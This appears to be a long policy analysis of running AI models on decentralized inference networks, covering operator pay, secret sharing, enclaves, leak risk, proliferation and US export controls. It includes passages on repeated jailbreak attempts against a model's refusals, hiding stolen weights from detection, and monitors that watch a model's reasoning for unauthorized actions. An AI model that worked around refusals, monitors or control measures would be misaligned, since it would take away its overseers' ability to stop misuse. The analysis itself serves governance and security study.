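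Darkbloom pays operators in cash, and its 50 best-paid operators earned a median of about $160 a month in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* (2026). Darkbloom had about 250 live nodes at its peak, so most operators presumably earned less. Operators receive everything customers pay for usage plus a base reward, which Darkbloom's *Earnings Calculator* puts at $10 a month for a Mac with 24 GB of memory and $40 for one with 512 GB. The base reward comes from a fixed monthly budget, so part of the pay is a subsidy.

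Darkbloom has warned its operators to expect to earn less. Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, told them that data centers now get about 20 times as much output from each Nvidia cluster as they did at the start of the year, and could cut prices by 90% and still make a profit. Tom's Hardware calculates that a 77% drop in operators' pay, matching the fall in Anthropic's token prices between May and October, would reduce the $160 to about $37.

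Salad, which rents out people's gaming computers, has many more machines. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports over 60,000 active graphics cards a day and prices from $0.02 an hour. At that price, a card rented all month would earn about $15 before Salad's share, while an RTX 4090 running around the clock uses $40 to $50 of electricity. The lowest price is probably for weaker cards that use less power, but the margin is thin.

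New tokens can attract hardware quickly. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2026, rewards operators for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that an RTX 5090 graphics card earned about $33.80 a day at one point, but that this fell to $17.19 as more people joined. A preprint cited in the article claims that the equivalent of 320,000 older cards was multiplying random numbers for Pearl and doing no useful AI work.

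| Network | Who pays operators | Reported pay | Reported supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkbloom | Customers, plus a base reward from Darkbloom | $160 a month (median of the top 50) | About 250 Macs at peak |
| Salad | Customers | A share of rental fees that start at $0.02 an hour | Over 60,000 cards a day |
| Pearl | Buyers of new tokens | $17.19 a day for an RTX 5090 | Equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090s, by one estimate |

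### Customers' money and new tokens on Chutes

Chutes sells inference with open models. It is one of more than 100 subnets on Bittensor, each of which is a separate market with its own token. Chutes pays its operators in newly issued subnet tokens, which they can sell for TAO, Bittensor's main currency, and then for dollars. Bittensor issues 3,600 TAO every day and uses most of it to support trading in the subnets' tokens.

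The rules in Bittensor's *Emissions* allow a rough estimate of what Chutes' operators receive. A subnet issues up to one token every 12 seconds for its participants, or 7,200 a day, and by default 41% go to operators. DefiLlama (2026), a site that tracks cryptocurrency projects, gives a price of $10.83 for Chutes' token on November 26, 2026:

7,200 × 0.41 × $10.83 ≈ $32,000 a day, or about $960,000 a month

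Customers paid Chutes about $388,000 in August, the last month for which DefiLlama's figure looks complete. The new tokens for operators were worth about two and a half times that amount, although the two figures are three months apart.

Operators receive customers' money only indirectly. Chutes spends all or most of its revenue buying back its own token, according to FalconX's *State of Bittensor* (2026), which supports the price at which operators sell. TAO Daily's *From $0 to $6M, Chutes Achieves Explosive Revenue Growth* (2025) claimed that these buybacks offset all the tokens issued to operators. At the later price, $388,000 would buy only about 40% of the tokens issued to operators in a month. Investors have to buy the rest, or operators have to keep them and hope the price rises.

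Pine Analytics' *Peeling back the layers of Bittensor's valuation* (2026) estimated a much larger subsidy, $22 to $40 of new tokens for every dollar of revenue. Pine counted all the TAO that Bittensor allotted to Chutes, about $52 million a year at the March 2026 price, but operators' pay is only part of what Chutes' participants receive. Pine also estimated revenue at $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year. DefiLlama's figures for January to August come to about $5.3 million a year, though they include "sponsored" inference, which outside customers may not have paid for.

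The estimate of $960,000 could be too high because a subnet can withhold operators' tokens. FalconX reports that 67 of 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their operators' rewards in April 2026, which reduced selling and helped the token price. Bittensor's newer rules give subnets that do this a smaller share of new TAO.

### When the token price falls

Operators' electricity and rent costs don't fall when the token they are paid in loses value. At the token's peak price of $104.42 in June 2025, a day's tokens for Chutes' operators would have been worth about $308,000. That would have paid for about 6,850 of Nvidia's H100 processors at $45 a day each, compared with about 710 at the November 2026 price. Operators who rent their machines have to stop soon after their pay falls below the rent, but those who own them can continue as long as their pay covers the electricity. As operators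 leave, the others divide the same number of tokens among fewer machines, until those who remain earn enough to stay.

Such falls are common. TAO itself dropped from around $539 to $158 over one winter, according to FXStreet's *Why are AI crypto coins crashing?*. Bittensor also halves the rate at which it issues TAO each time the total issued reaches a set threshold. Pine expected the next halving in late 2026 or 2027, but at 3,600 TAO a day the network won't reach that threshold until about the start of 2030.

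A fall in the token's price would also make secret weights easier to steal. Suppose a network has 1,000 machines, a thief owns 100 of them, and pay just covers everyone's costs. If the token loses two-thirds of its value, pay covers the costs of only about 333 machines. Honest operators leave, but the thief wants the weights and can afford to run at a loss. Once 333 machines remain, the thief's share has risen from 10% to 30%. By the earlier calculation for committees of 21, the thief's chance of being able to recover the secret rises from one in 740,000 to one in 38 per committee. At $45 a machine per day, staying would cost the thief at most $4,500 a day.

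### The cost of a million tokens

The price a network has to charge depends on how many tokens its machines generate in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ millions of tokens per hour

c0mpute's demonstration used seven workstation cards to generate 30 tokens a second for one user. If each card costs an assumed $1.50 an hour, the network pays $10.50 an hour for 108,000 tokens, or about $97 per million. Pine Analytics puts the cost of running an H100 at $40 to $50 a day, or $1.67 to $2.08 an hour. At that rate, seven processors would cost $108 to $135 per million tokens. (The H100 is a data-center processor, so its price is only a guide to the cost of workstation cards.)

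Serving many users at once is much cheaper. A card must read its weights from memory for every pass, whether it serves one user or twenty, so extra users add little time at first. The table is based on each user still getting 30 tokens a second.

| Users at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million at $1.50 an hour | Cost per million at $45 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | $97 | $122 |
| 12 | 360 | $8.10 | $10.13 |
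| 50 | 1,500 | $1.94 | $2.43 |
| 150 | 4,500 | $0.65 | $0.81 |

Pine Analytics puts the market price of DeepSeek V3, an open model roughly the size of GLM-5.2, at $0.40 to $0.80 per million tokens. Seven cards would have to serve about 150 users around the clock for their cost per token to approach the top of that range, and that cost would double if they sat idle half the time. Delphi Digital is still waiting for independent tests of c0mpute with many users.

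Home internet connections may be too slow to serve many users at once, because the traffic between nodes grows with each user. At the 32 KB per token used earlier, a 100 Mbps connection can carry about 380 tokens a second, enough for 12 users. At that limit, the network would have to charge at least about $8 per million tokens. A model with smaller activations could serve more people, and operators in data centers have much faster connections.

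Networks that put a whole model on each machine avoid this limit. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists $0.07 per million generated tokens for gpt-oss-20b and $0.25 to $0.75 for its versions of Gemma 4 26B. To earn $160 a month from Gemma's output at $0.25, a Mac would still have to generate 640 million tokens, or nearly 250 a second without a break. Customers also pay for the tokens they send, so the number needed is actually lower.

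It is less clear whether a large token-paid network is cheaper than a data center. Pine Analytics estimates that Chutes would cost $1.41 per million tokens without its subsidy, more than most of the competitors it lists. This estimate assumes customers would cover the whole subsidy, including the shares that go to the subnet's owner and validators. Counting only the operators' 41% gives about $0.58, which is within DeepSeek's price range. Both figures depend on Pine's estimate of 101 billion tokens a day and would double if the true volume were half that.

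Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that leading open models cost 30% to 60% as much as the closed models they nearly matched. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's price at $0.62 per million tokens in October 2026, presumably an average that includes many cheap input tokens, not the list price for generated text. A developer that charges more for a closed model could pay operators more, but it could use the same revenue to pay a data center instead.

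Secret sharing would cost far more than even the highest of these prices could cover. At the 2 minutes 40 seconds per token estimated earlier, one stream takes about five years to generate a million tokens. Two operators who each kept a 64-bit share of 744 billion weights in graphics memory would need about 124 cards between them. At $1.50 an hour per card, those million tokens would cost $8.3 million. Even if the best speedups from guessing tokens ahead (sixfold) and processing inputs together (25-fold) could be combined in full, the cost would still be about $55,000 per million tokens.

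Enclaves run models at close to normal speed, so they are the only credible way to keep weights secret that could be competitively priced. However, they require the most expensive machines.

### What a laboratory would gain

Laboratories need a lot of computing capacity, and Patidar and colleagues argue that large clouds charge a premium for confidential machines and offer too few of them. A decentralized network might add some capacity. But in March 2026, the TAO that Bittensor issued each day was worth about $990,000 in total. That would rent 22,000 H100s at $45 each per day, not many more than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Operators receive less than half of Bittensor's rewards, and many of them do work other than inference.

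Current traffic is also small. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) compares a group of providers with OpenRouter, a marketplace that is only a rough stand-in for a large laboratory, which sells most of its service directly.

| Provider | Reported volume | Tokens per day | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkbloom | Over 600 million in total by mid-2026 | Not given | Apparently Darkbloom |
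| Dolphin | 9,400 a second | 0.8 billion | Dolphin |
| Chutes | 101 billion a day in March 2026 | 101 billion | Pine Analytics, from an unnamed source |
| Seven crypto-native providers | 226 billion a day in October 2026 | 226 billion | EconoTimes |
| OpenRouter | 137 trillion in one week of September 2026 | 19.6 trillion | EconoTimes |

The seven providers' volume equals about 1% of OpenRouter's, and Venice, a centralized service, accounts for 87 billion of their 226 billion tokens a day. Dolphin would reach its lifetime total of 3.2 billion tokens in four days at 9,400 tokens a second, so that rate probably describes capacity or a busy period. The seven providers' October volume was 7.5 times their January level, which implies a combined 30 billion or so tokens a day in January, far less than Pine's March figure for Chutes alone. The seven may not include Chutes, or the two counts may measure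 different traffic.

Networks also depend on marketplaces for customers. OpenRouter is Darkbloom's main client, and when it began to favor faster providers, Darkbloom operators with ordinary Macs lost business. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and found that someone had used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. A laboratory with its own customers wouldn't need OpenRouter, but it would suffer more from such an incident.

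A network could serve places where the laboratory has no data center. This advantage shrinks if the model needs enclaves, since few people outside data centers own suitable servers. The network would also compete with on-premises installation, which Google already offers for Gemini. Many scattered machines can also survive a local failure. John Federico, whose startup Evolving Edge is building a network of home computers, told IEEE Spectrum that it could lose 100 of 250,000 nodes "and it wouldn't matter". But if the laboratory kept control of the decryption keys, a failure of its key service could stop every node from restarting. A company that has to obey government orders to withdraw a model also gains little from a network designed to resist such orders.

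A smaller developer can buy capacity from a company it knows. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (in Russian) reports that Thinking Machines Lab will pay the cloud company Crusoe $65 million a year to run its Inkling models, its own fine-tuned models and two versions of GLM. Crusoe operates the dedicated Nvidia machines and guarantees a level of service. A decentralized network would have to be cheap enough to win such a customer despite having no company responsible for the service.

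### How rarely the weights could leak

A developer that cares only about money should move to a network if:

yearly saving > added chance of a leak per year × value of the weights

"Added" means in excess of the risk in its present data centers. Dividing the saving by the value of the weights gives the highest added risk worth taking. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

| Assumption | Amount |
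|---|---|
| Laboratory's yearly spending on inference | $1 billion |
| Part that it moves to the network | 10%, or $100 million |
| Saving on that part | 30%, or $30 million |
| Loss if the weights leak | $3 billion |

If decentralized hosting saves the laboratory $30 million a year and a leak would lose it $3 billion, the laboratory breaks even at an added leak risk of 1% a year. If 250 operators each held the whole model, staying within that limit would require each operator's chance of leaking it to be no more than about 1 in 25,000 a year. At the 1% chance per operator assumed earlier, the expected loss would be about $2.8 billion a year, more than 90 times the saving.

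Starting with a small trial doesn't help much, because moving 1% of the laboratory's work would save only $3 million but still put the whole model on strangers' machines. The highest acceptable risk of a leak would then be 0.1%. Moving more work increases the savings relative to the possible loss, but it usually requires more operators, each of whom may be able to leak the model.

The value of the weights is the hardest number to estimate. It is the profit the developer would lose if others had the model, not the training cost, which is already spent. That profit may not last long. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If so, a developer could wait until open models had caught up with an old model before putting it on a network, and would then have much less to lose from a leak. But customers could by then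 get something equally good from an open model, so the old one might not earn much. A leak could also reveal methods the developer still uses in newer models.

Operators' pay also affects the risk that they will steal the weights, since a dishonest operator on an open network has little else to lose. A well-paid Darkbloom operator earns about $1,900 a year. An operator with eight H100s earning $45 a day each would take in about $131,000 a year, most of which would go to costs. For either operator, a $1 million offer for the weights would equal many years' profit. A network could pay more to make honesty worthwhile, but the extra pay would use up the savings meant to attract the developer.

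### Owners with less to lose

The calculation is different for people who trained a model together on a network. They have no data center of their own, so they may have to choose between hosting the model on the network and publishing it. In the ownership scheme that Pluralis proposes, they earn nothing from a public model. If they host it and the weights leak after two years, they have earned two years of income and are otherwise roughly where they would have been if they had published at the start. With a 20% chance of a leak each year, the model would stay secret for five years on average.

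Nobody seems to have tested this with a valuable model. Covenant-72B, which contributors trained on Bittensor, has an open license. Its subnet, Templar, had a market value of $98 million in March 2026 but no outside revenue, according to Pine Analytics. In BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), Chutes reports training an 8-billion-parameter model for $6,500. Few people would go to much trouble to steal a model that costs so little to reproduce. The same press release describes Gamma, a proposal to let subnets pay for inference on other subnets with some of their new tokens. This would make it cheaper for subnets to host their models but would make them more dependent on token prices.

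A small firm with a specialized model has less at stake than a laboratory, but also less to save. Suppose it has further trained a 70-billion-parameter open model on its own data, and the result is worth $250,000 to it. The firm can run the model on one H100 for about $16,400 a year, by Pine Analytics' figures. A network 30% cheaper would save it about $4,900 a year, which would justify an added leak risk of up to 2% a year. That is twice the risk the laboratory could accept, and few thieves would target the firm. But many firms wouldn't bother to move for $4,900, especially if the model could reveal customers' records.

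Some model owners may already have moved to decentralized networks. Chutes' revenue includes fees for hosting private instances, and Delphi Digital considers startups that build AI into their products the most likely customers for these networks. The financial case is strongest for a firm whose model needs hundreds of processors to serve its customers but would be of little use to anyone else. It is weaker for the owner of a frontier model, which also needs many processors but is useful to almost everyone.

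## What hosting would do to proliferation and compute governance

A developer deciding whether to use a network counts a leak as lost profit. But others could bear much of the harm, such as a company whose systems a criminal breaks into with the stolen model. They have no say in the developer's decision, which is one reason governments take an interest in where powerful models run.

### Three ways a dangerous model could reach strangers

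People use "proliferation" for three scenarios that remove different safeguards. The weights could leak from the network, and whoever got them could run the model anywhere. The network could keep the weights secret but let anyone use the model, with nobody able to refuse a customer. Or someone could steal a model from a laboratory's data center and use the network to serve it.

| Safeguard | Weights leak from the network | Weights stay secret, but anyone can use the model | Model stolen elsewhere, served on the network |
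|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | A thief can retrain the model to drop them | Remain, but users can keep looking for ways around them | The thief can remove them before uploading the model |
| Account bans | Lost | Lost if a new account costs nothing | Lost |
| Usage monitoring | Lost | Lost unless the network's software does it | Lost |
| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible | Possible only if enough operators cooperate | The network might remove the model, but the thief keeps a copy |

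The middle column describes a network that nobody controls. If the developer held the keys, as Manifold's design would allow, it could keep most of these safeguards as long as the weights stayed secret.

Refusals work much better when a company can also ban people. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, the model refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests. If each new attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 30 times has a 93% chance. A company can close the account long before the thirtieth attempt. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky and watches for abuse by these users across several conversations, which a network without lasting accounts could not do.

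A network can make a stolen model more useful to the thief by serving it, even though the network didn't cause the theft. A model that fills 2 TB needs at least 25 H100 processors with 80 GB of memory each. A thief could rent these from an ordinary cloud company, which might ask for identification and would probably act on a complaint from the laboratory. A permissionless network might not check the thief's identity or act on a complaint.

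The methods that keep a laboratory's weights secret would also help a thief hide stolen ones. An operator who can't read the contents of a virtual machine can't tell whether it holds a stolen model. The laboratory could publish a fingerprint of the stolen file, but the thief could change the fingerprint by altering a single weight. The laboratory could instead send questions to a suspected service and compare the answers with those of its own model. Even a clear match would help only if somebody could remove the model from the network.

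### What open hosting would have changed in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI decided to sell Astra while holding back some of its capabilities. In one test with 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend that access to other defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

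It enforces this limit through the model's refusals, classifiers, restrictions on particular accounts, and later reviews of suspicious use. If Astra ran on a network that nobody controlled, only the refusals would be certain to remain, because they are part of the weights. Customers could try to get around the refusals as many times as they could pay for.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in case the model itself does something nobody authorized, and the monitor can stop a task automatically. A network could run such a monitor next to the model inside an enclave, but its alerts would be of limited use if nobody received them. Somebody would also have to correct the monitor's mistakes, since OpenAI expects it to interrupt some legitimate work.

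OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these protections. Open hosting would have changed nothing at that stage, since a developer can keep a model off a network for as long as it likes. If OpenAI had discovered a serious problem a month after the release, however, it could have switched off its own service the same day, but not a model that hundreds of independent operators could run without its permission.

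Anthropic has had to withdraw two models after releasing them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

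National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. On a network without central control, Fable's customers would not have lost access for 19 days. But anyone who knew how to bypass the safeguards could have kept doing so, and Anthropic could not have installed better ones.

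### How much a few months are worth

Supporters of open hosting can argue that a leak matters little because open models will soon match the leaked model. Several groups have estimated how soon. National Law Review reports the figures from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives those from the UK AI Security Institute.

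| Source | Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) | Open and closed models in general | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading open models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says frontier cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

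The harm from a leak therefore depends on the model's age. If the lag is six months and the weights leak on the day of release, criminals get the model's abilities six months early. If the weights leak five months after release, criminals get those abilities only one month early.

The months lost to a leak can matter a great deal for a new model, because defenders could have used them to repair their systems. Suppose a software company gets early access to a model like Astra. It spends one month searching its code for flaws and another writing and testing repairs, and its customers take two more months to install them. If criminals have to wait four months for an equally capable open model, most customers are protected in time. If the weights leak after one month, criminals have three months to find the same flaws in unrepaired systems.

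The plans for both withheld models included this kind of head start. The US government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and OpenAI gave defenders early access to Astra's cyber capabilities. The software company in the example would have three months to spare with a seven-month lag, but none with a four-month lag. Some equipment never gets repaired, so more time wouldn't help its owners.

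A delay of four to seven months would also help defenders less against biological weapons. Immunizing a population is slower than updating software, and developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than the delay would last. Keeping the weights secret would still postpone the danger.

The estimates also come from a period when the leading laboratories' weights mostly stayed secret. If a frontier model's weights leaked, other developers could study them, build on them and use the model to produce training data. Later open models might then arrive sooner than the current lag suggests. A leak can therefore do lasting damage to defenders even if open developers would have matched that model within a few months.

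### Why governments watch the chips

Once weights are public, governments can do little to control who has them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. Many proposals focus on computing power ("compute").

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments can use computing power to see who is able to develop powerful models, influence who gets that computing power, and enforce rules. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and the buildings that house them and the electricity they use are hard to hide. Because chips are physical objects, a seller can refuse to supply them, whereas a file can spread without limit. Officials can also count chips and estimate how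 much computation they can do. Only a few companies design the best chips, manufacture them or build the machinery needed to make them.

Most AI developers rent their chips, which also gives cloud companies a role in regulating AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that these companies protect the models they host, keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. A government would then need to deal with only a few companies.

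The United States adopted a rule of this kind in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, responds to Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips but rent them in other countries. The bureau wants to limit their ability to train and run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work.

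Under the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide too much computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this equals about 758 H100s. Exporters have to find out how the data center checks its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, the government presumes the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

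### What scattered inference would weaken

A permissionless network lacks the kind of company that the proposal by Heim, Fist and colleagues relies on. An operator on Darkbloom, for example, receives encrypted requests and isn't supposed to know who sent them. The coordinator might know, but a network without a coordinator may have nobody who can identify customers, keep records or cut anyone off.

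Splitting the work among many sites doesn't automatically avoid the new rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies across linked data centers, including those linked digitally that share resources or balance workloads as a unified whole. Many decentralized networks fit that description. The rule also covers customers who provide models to companies in the listed countries, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid it simply by renting through an intermediary.

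According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), anyone who possesses or is responsible for advanced AI chips may need a license, including a data center operator that had no part in importing them. A foreign operator that contributed many of these chips to an anonymous network might be unable to show who was using them, and suppliers could then refuse to sell it more.

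But most networks are probably too small for this to matter. By the previous section's estimate, operators' pay on Chutes, at the November 2026 token price, could rent about 710 H100s, or about 11.2 million units. A Chinese company could therefore buy the entire output of a network that size without reaching the limit. It is also unclear whether a room in someone's home counts as a data center. Ordinary Macs presumably don't contain the controlled chips, and National Law Review points out that the text doesn't cover data centers in the United States.

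The limit is also far above what a thief needs. A company with 758 H100s could hold about 30 copies of a 2 TB model, but one copy is enough for a criminal group or small intelligence operation. No export rule based on such large quantities would catch a group running one copy. Scattered networks would therefore do more to deprive cloud companies of the chance to notice small-scale misuse than to weaken the new limit.

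Decentralized inference networks might also make it harder to distinguish running a model from training it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many answers, scores them and adjusts the weights based on the scores. Producing the answers is inference, so a network that looks ordinary could do a large part of the training work. An official who counted only large training clusters would miss that part.

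Governments would still have some advantages. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 TB, so holding them would take 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each. If each card were in a different home and passing activations to the next took 25 milliseconds, each pass through the model would include 1.1 seconds of network delay. Processing several batches at once can hide some of that delay, but 18 H100s in three servers would avoid most of it.

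Operators who want to serve frontier-sized models at a reasonable speed will usually buy data-center chips, and a few companies sell nearly all of them. Governments can track these chips when they are new, but tracking becomes harder once owners resell them. A purchase of three servers is also unlikely to attract much attention.

Networks that pay in cryptocurrency also publish their payment records. Anyone can see which addresses received a network's tokens and how many, which is how outsiders can estimate Chutes' income. A cloud company's bills are private. When operators exchange tokens for dollars, the exchange usually checks their identity, so investigators with a court order may be able to find them. But these records only help identify the people who were paid to run a model, and an investigator may want to know who asked it to write malicious code. MeshLLM has no token, so it has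 no such records.

### Whether sending weights abroad is an export

In January 2025, the United States introduced its first control on the weights of closed models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a license to send such weights to any country, and the government would have denied it by default for most destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security didn't think any existing model had reached the threshold, but expected some to do so soon.

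The control exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. The second exemption reflected a version of the argument that secrecy matters less once open models have caught up, though it was based on training compute rather than on what a model could do.

The export control on closed model weights had no practical effect. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to comply. The November 2026 rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the control on weights, and the replacement covers chips and remote access to them. Closed weights therefore no longer appear to have a general export control of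 their own.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic went further in treating access to a model as an export, even though customers never received the weights. Mondaq's article calls this unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had advised that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter. Congress has considered a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau clearer authority, but WilmerHale noted in November that it had not become law.

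None of these measures was written with secret shares in mind, but an older rule on encryption helps show how export controls might apply to them. Under section 734.18 of the US Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad isn't an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it, only the intended recipient can decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The table applies this rule to decentralized networks. No court or regulator appears to have decided the less certain cases.

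| What reaches a foreign node | Probable position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Readable weights | An export, though closed weights no longer have their own license requirement; sanctions and individual orders still apply |
| Encrypted weights that the node only stores | Not an export if the encryption and location meet the conditions |
| Encrypted weights that an enclave decrypts and runs | Uncertain: the exemption covers sending and storing, and the weights become readable inside a chip abroad |
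| One secret share | Uncertain: it reveals nothing alone, but the exemption was written for encryption |
| Enough shares to recover the weights, held by foreign operators | Probably an export, since together they have everything they need |
| Only the model's answers | Traditionally not an export; the June 2026 letter treated access as one |

A developer might keep one necessary share in the United States so that foreign operators never had enough shares to recover the weights. This could strengthen the developer's legal position, but generating each token would require messages to and from the American machine.

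Hiding the weights mathematically wouldn't help against an order like the June letter, which applied to use of the model. The order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, so even a network limited to American nodes would have needed to know each customer's nationality. Anthropic has its customers' names and payment details and still couldn't determine their nationalities in time. An anonymous network would have had to shut down or disobey the order.

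### The American argument over open weights

Policymakers in Washington spent much of 2026 arguing about models that anyone can download. The pressure grew in July, when Kimi K3 came within three points of the best closed American model on a widely used index, according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. Chinese models, most of them open, already processed nearly 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

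GZERO Media reports that the White House considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to access their models. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, objected that such a ban would create "a small number of single points of failure". Microsoft and Nvidia also make money when others run open models, since they sell cloud services and chips.

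Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called freely downloadable models with advanced cyber capabilities "a serious concern". Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, feared that if open models dominated, the state would be left to provide AI and nobody would pay for further progress. He later said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese models, and OpenAI said his comments were not its official position. Some analysts think both companies simply want to remove competitors.

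Others want the United States to release better open models of its own. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told Rogin and Frankel that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI wouldn't be enough to lead. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor", which normally means legal protection for those who meet certain conditions.

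A ban on Chinese models would make decentralized networks that already hold copies more attractive to people who wanted to keep using those models, much as in Delphi Digital's hypothetical about GLM-6. Strong American open models would give customers less reason to want Claude or GPT on such a network. Neither side in this debate has proposed running withheld models on strangers' machines. Under that arrangement, the laboratories would lose control of the weights and the public still could not inspect them.

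### Whether a network could enforce rules by vote

Supporters of decentralization reply that central control is dangerous too. The June letter gave them a good example. At a G7 meeting that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned of the harm if the United States could turn off "the switch" overnight. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models can prevent a top-down system in which a government interferes with access to information. Sastry, Heim and colleagues share some of this worry, warning that badly designed compute controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

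Pluralis accepts that no single party could inspect or disable its kind of model, and suggests that participants enforce usage rules together. If they vote to remove a model, change its filters or ban a customer, the network needs a way to make operators obey. If operators hold readable weights, those who lose the vote can keep running the model among themselves. With secret sharing, a group large enough to run the model could also ignore the result. Enclaves would help more, because their software could keep the weights locked unless the vote allowed their use. The rule would then be about as secure as the chip, which an operator with $1,000 of equipment may be able to defeat.

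Somebody also has to decide who votes. An attacker could use Sybil identities to decide the result if each node had one vote, or buy influence if each token did. Templar, a Bittensor subnet, had a market value of $98 million. If the owners of half the tokens voted, anyone with slightly more than a quarter of all tokens would have a majority. At Templar's valuation, that stake would cost about $25 million, though buying so many tokens would push the price up. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a state-backed thief easily could. Operators also earn money from every customer, so they have a reason to vote against bans.

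Voters would also need to see a customer's prompts to judge whether the customer was attacking someone, but the network promises to keep prompts private. The network could encrypt its records and divide the key among a committee, which would open them only after a complaint. But a victim who doesn't know which model an attacker used can't complain to the right network. Committee members could also pool their shares of the key and read customers' records without leaving a trace.

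A ban works only if the customer can't return under another name. The network could require a deposit from each customer and keep it if the customer breaks the rules. This would deter casual misuse, but innocent customers would lose their deposits whenever a filter wrongly flagged them. Security researchers would be at particular risk, because their work often looks like an attack.

Voting is also too slow for responding to an attack in progress, though removing an old model or approving a new filter can usually wait a day. Anthropic took 90 minutes to contain the April 2026 intrusion after learning of it. If a network took one day to vote, a single user at c0mpute's speed of 30 tokens a second could generate about 2.6 million tokens before the vote closed.

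The network could elect five people to handle emergencies and let any three of them suspend the model immediately. They could respond about as quickly as a company if they shared shifts and received reliable alarms. But a government could also pressure three of them to suspend the model, and customers who had joined the network to avoid a central shutdown mechanism would be subject to one again.
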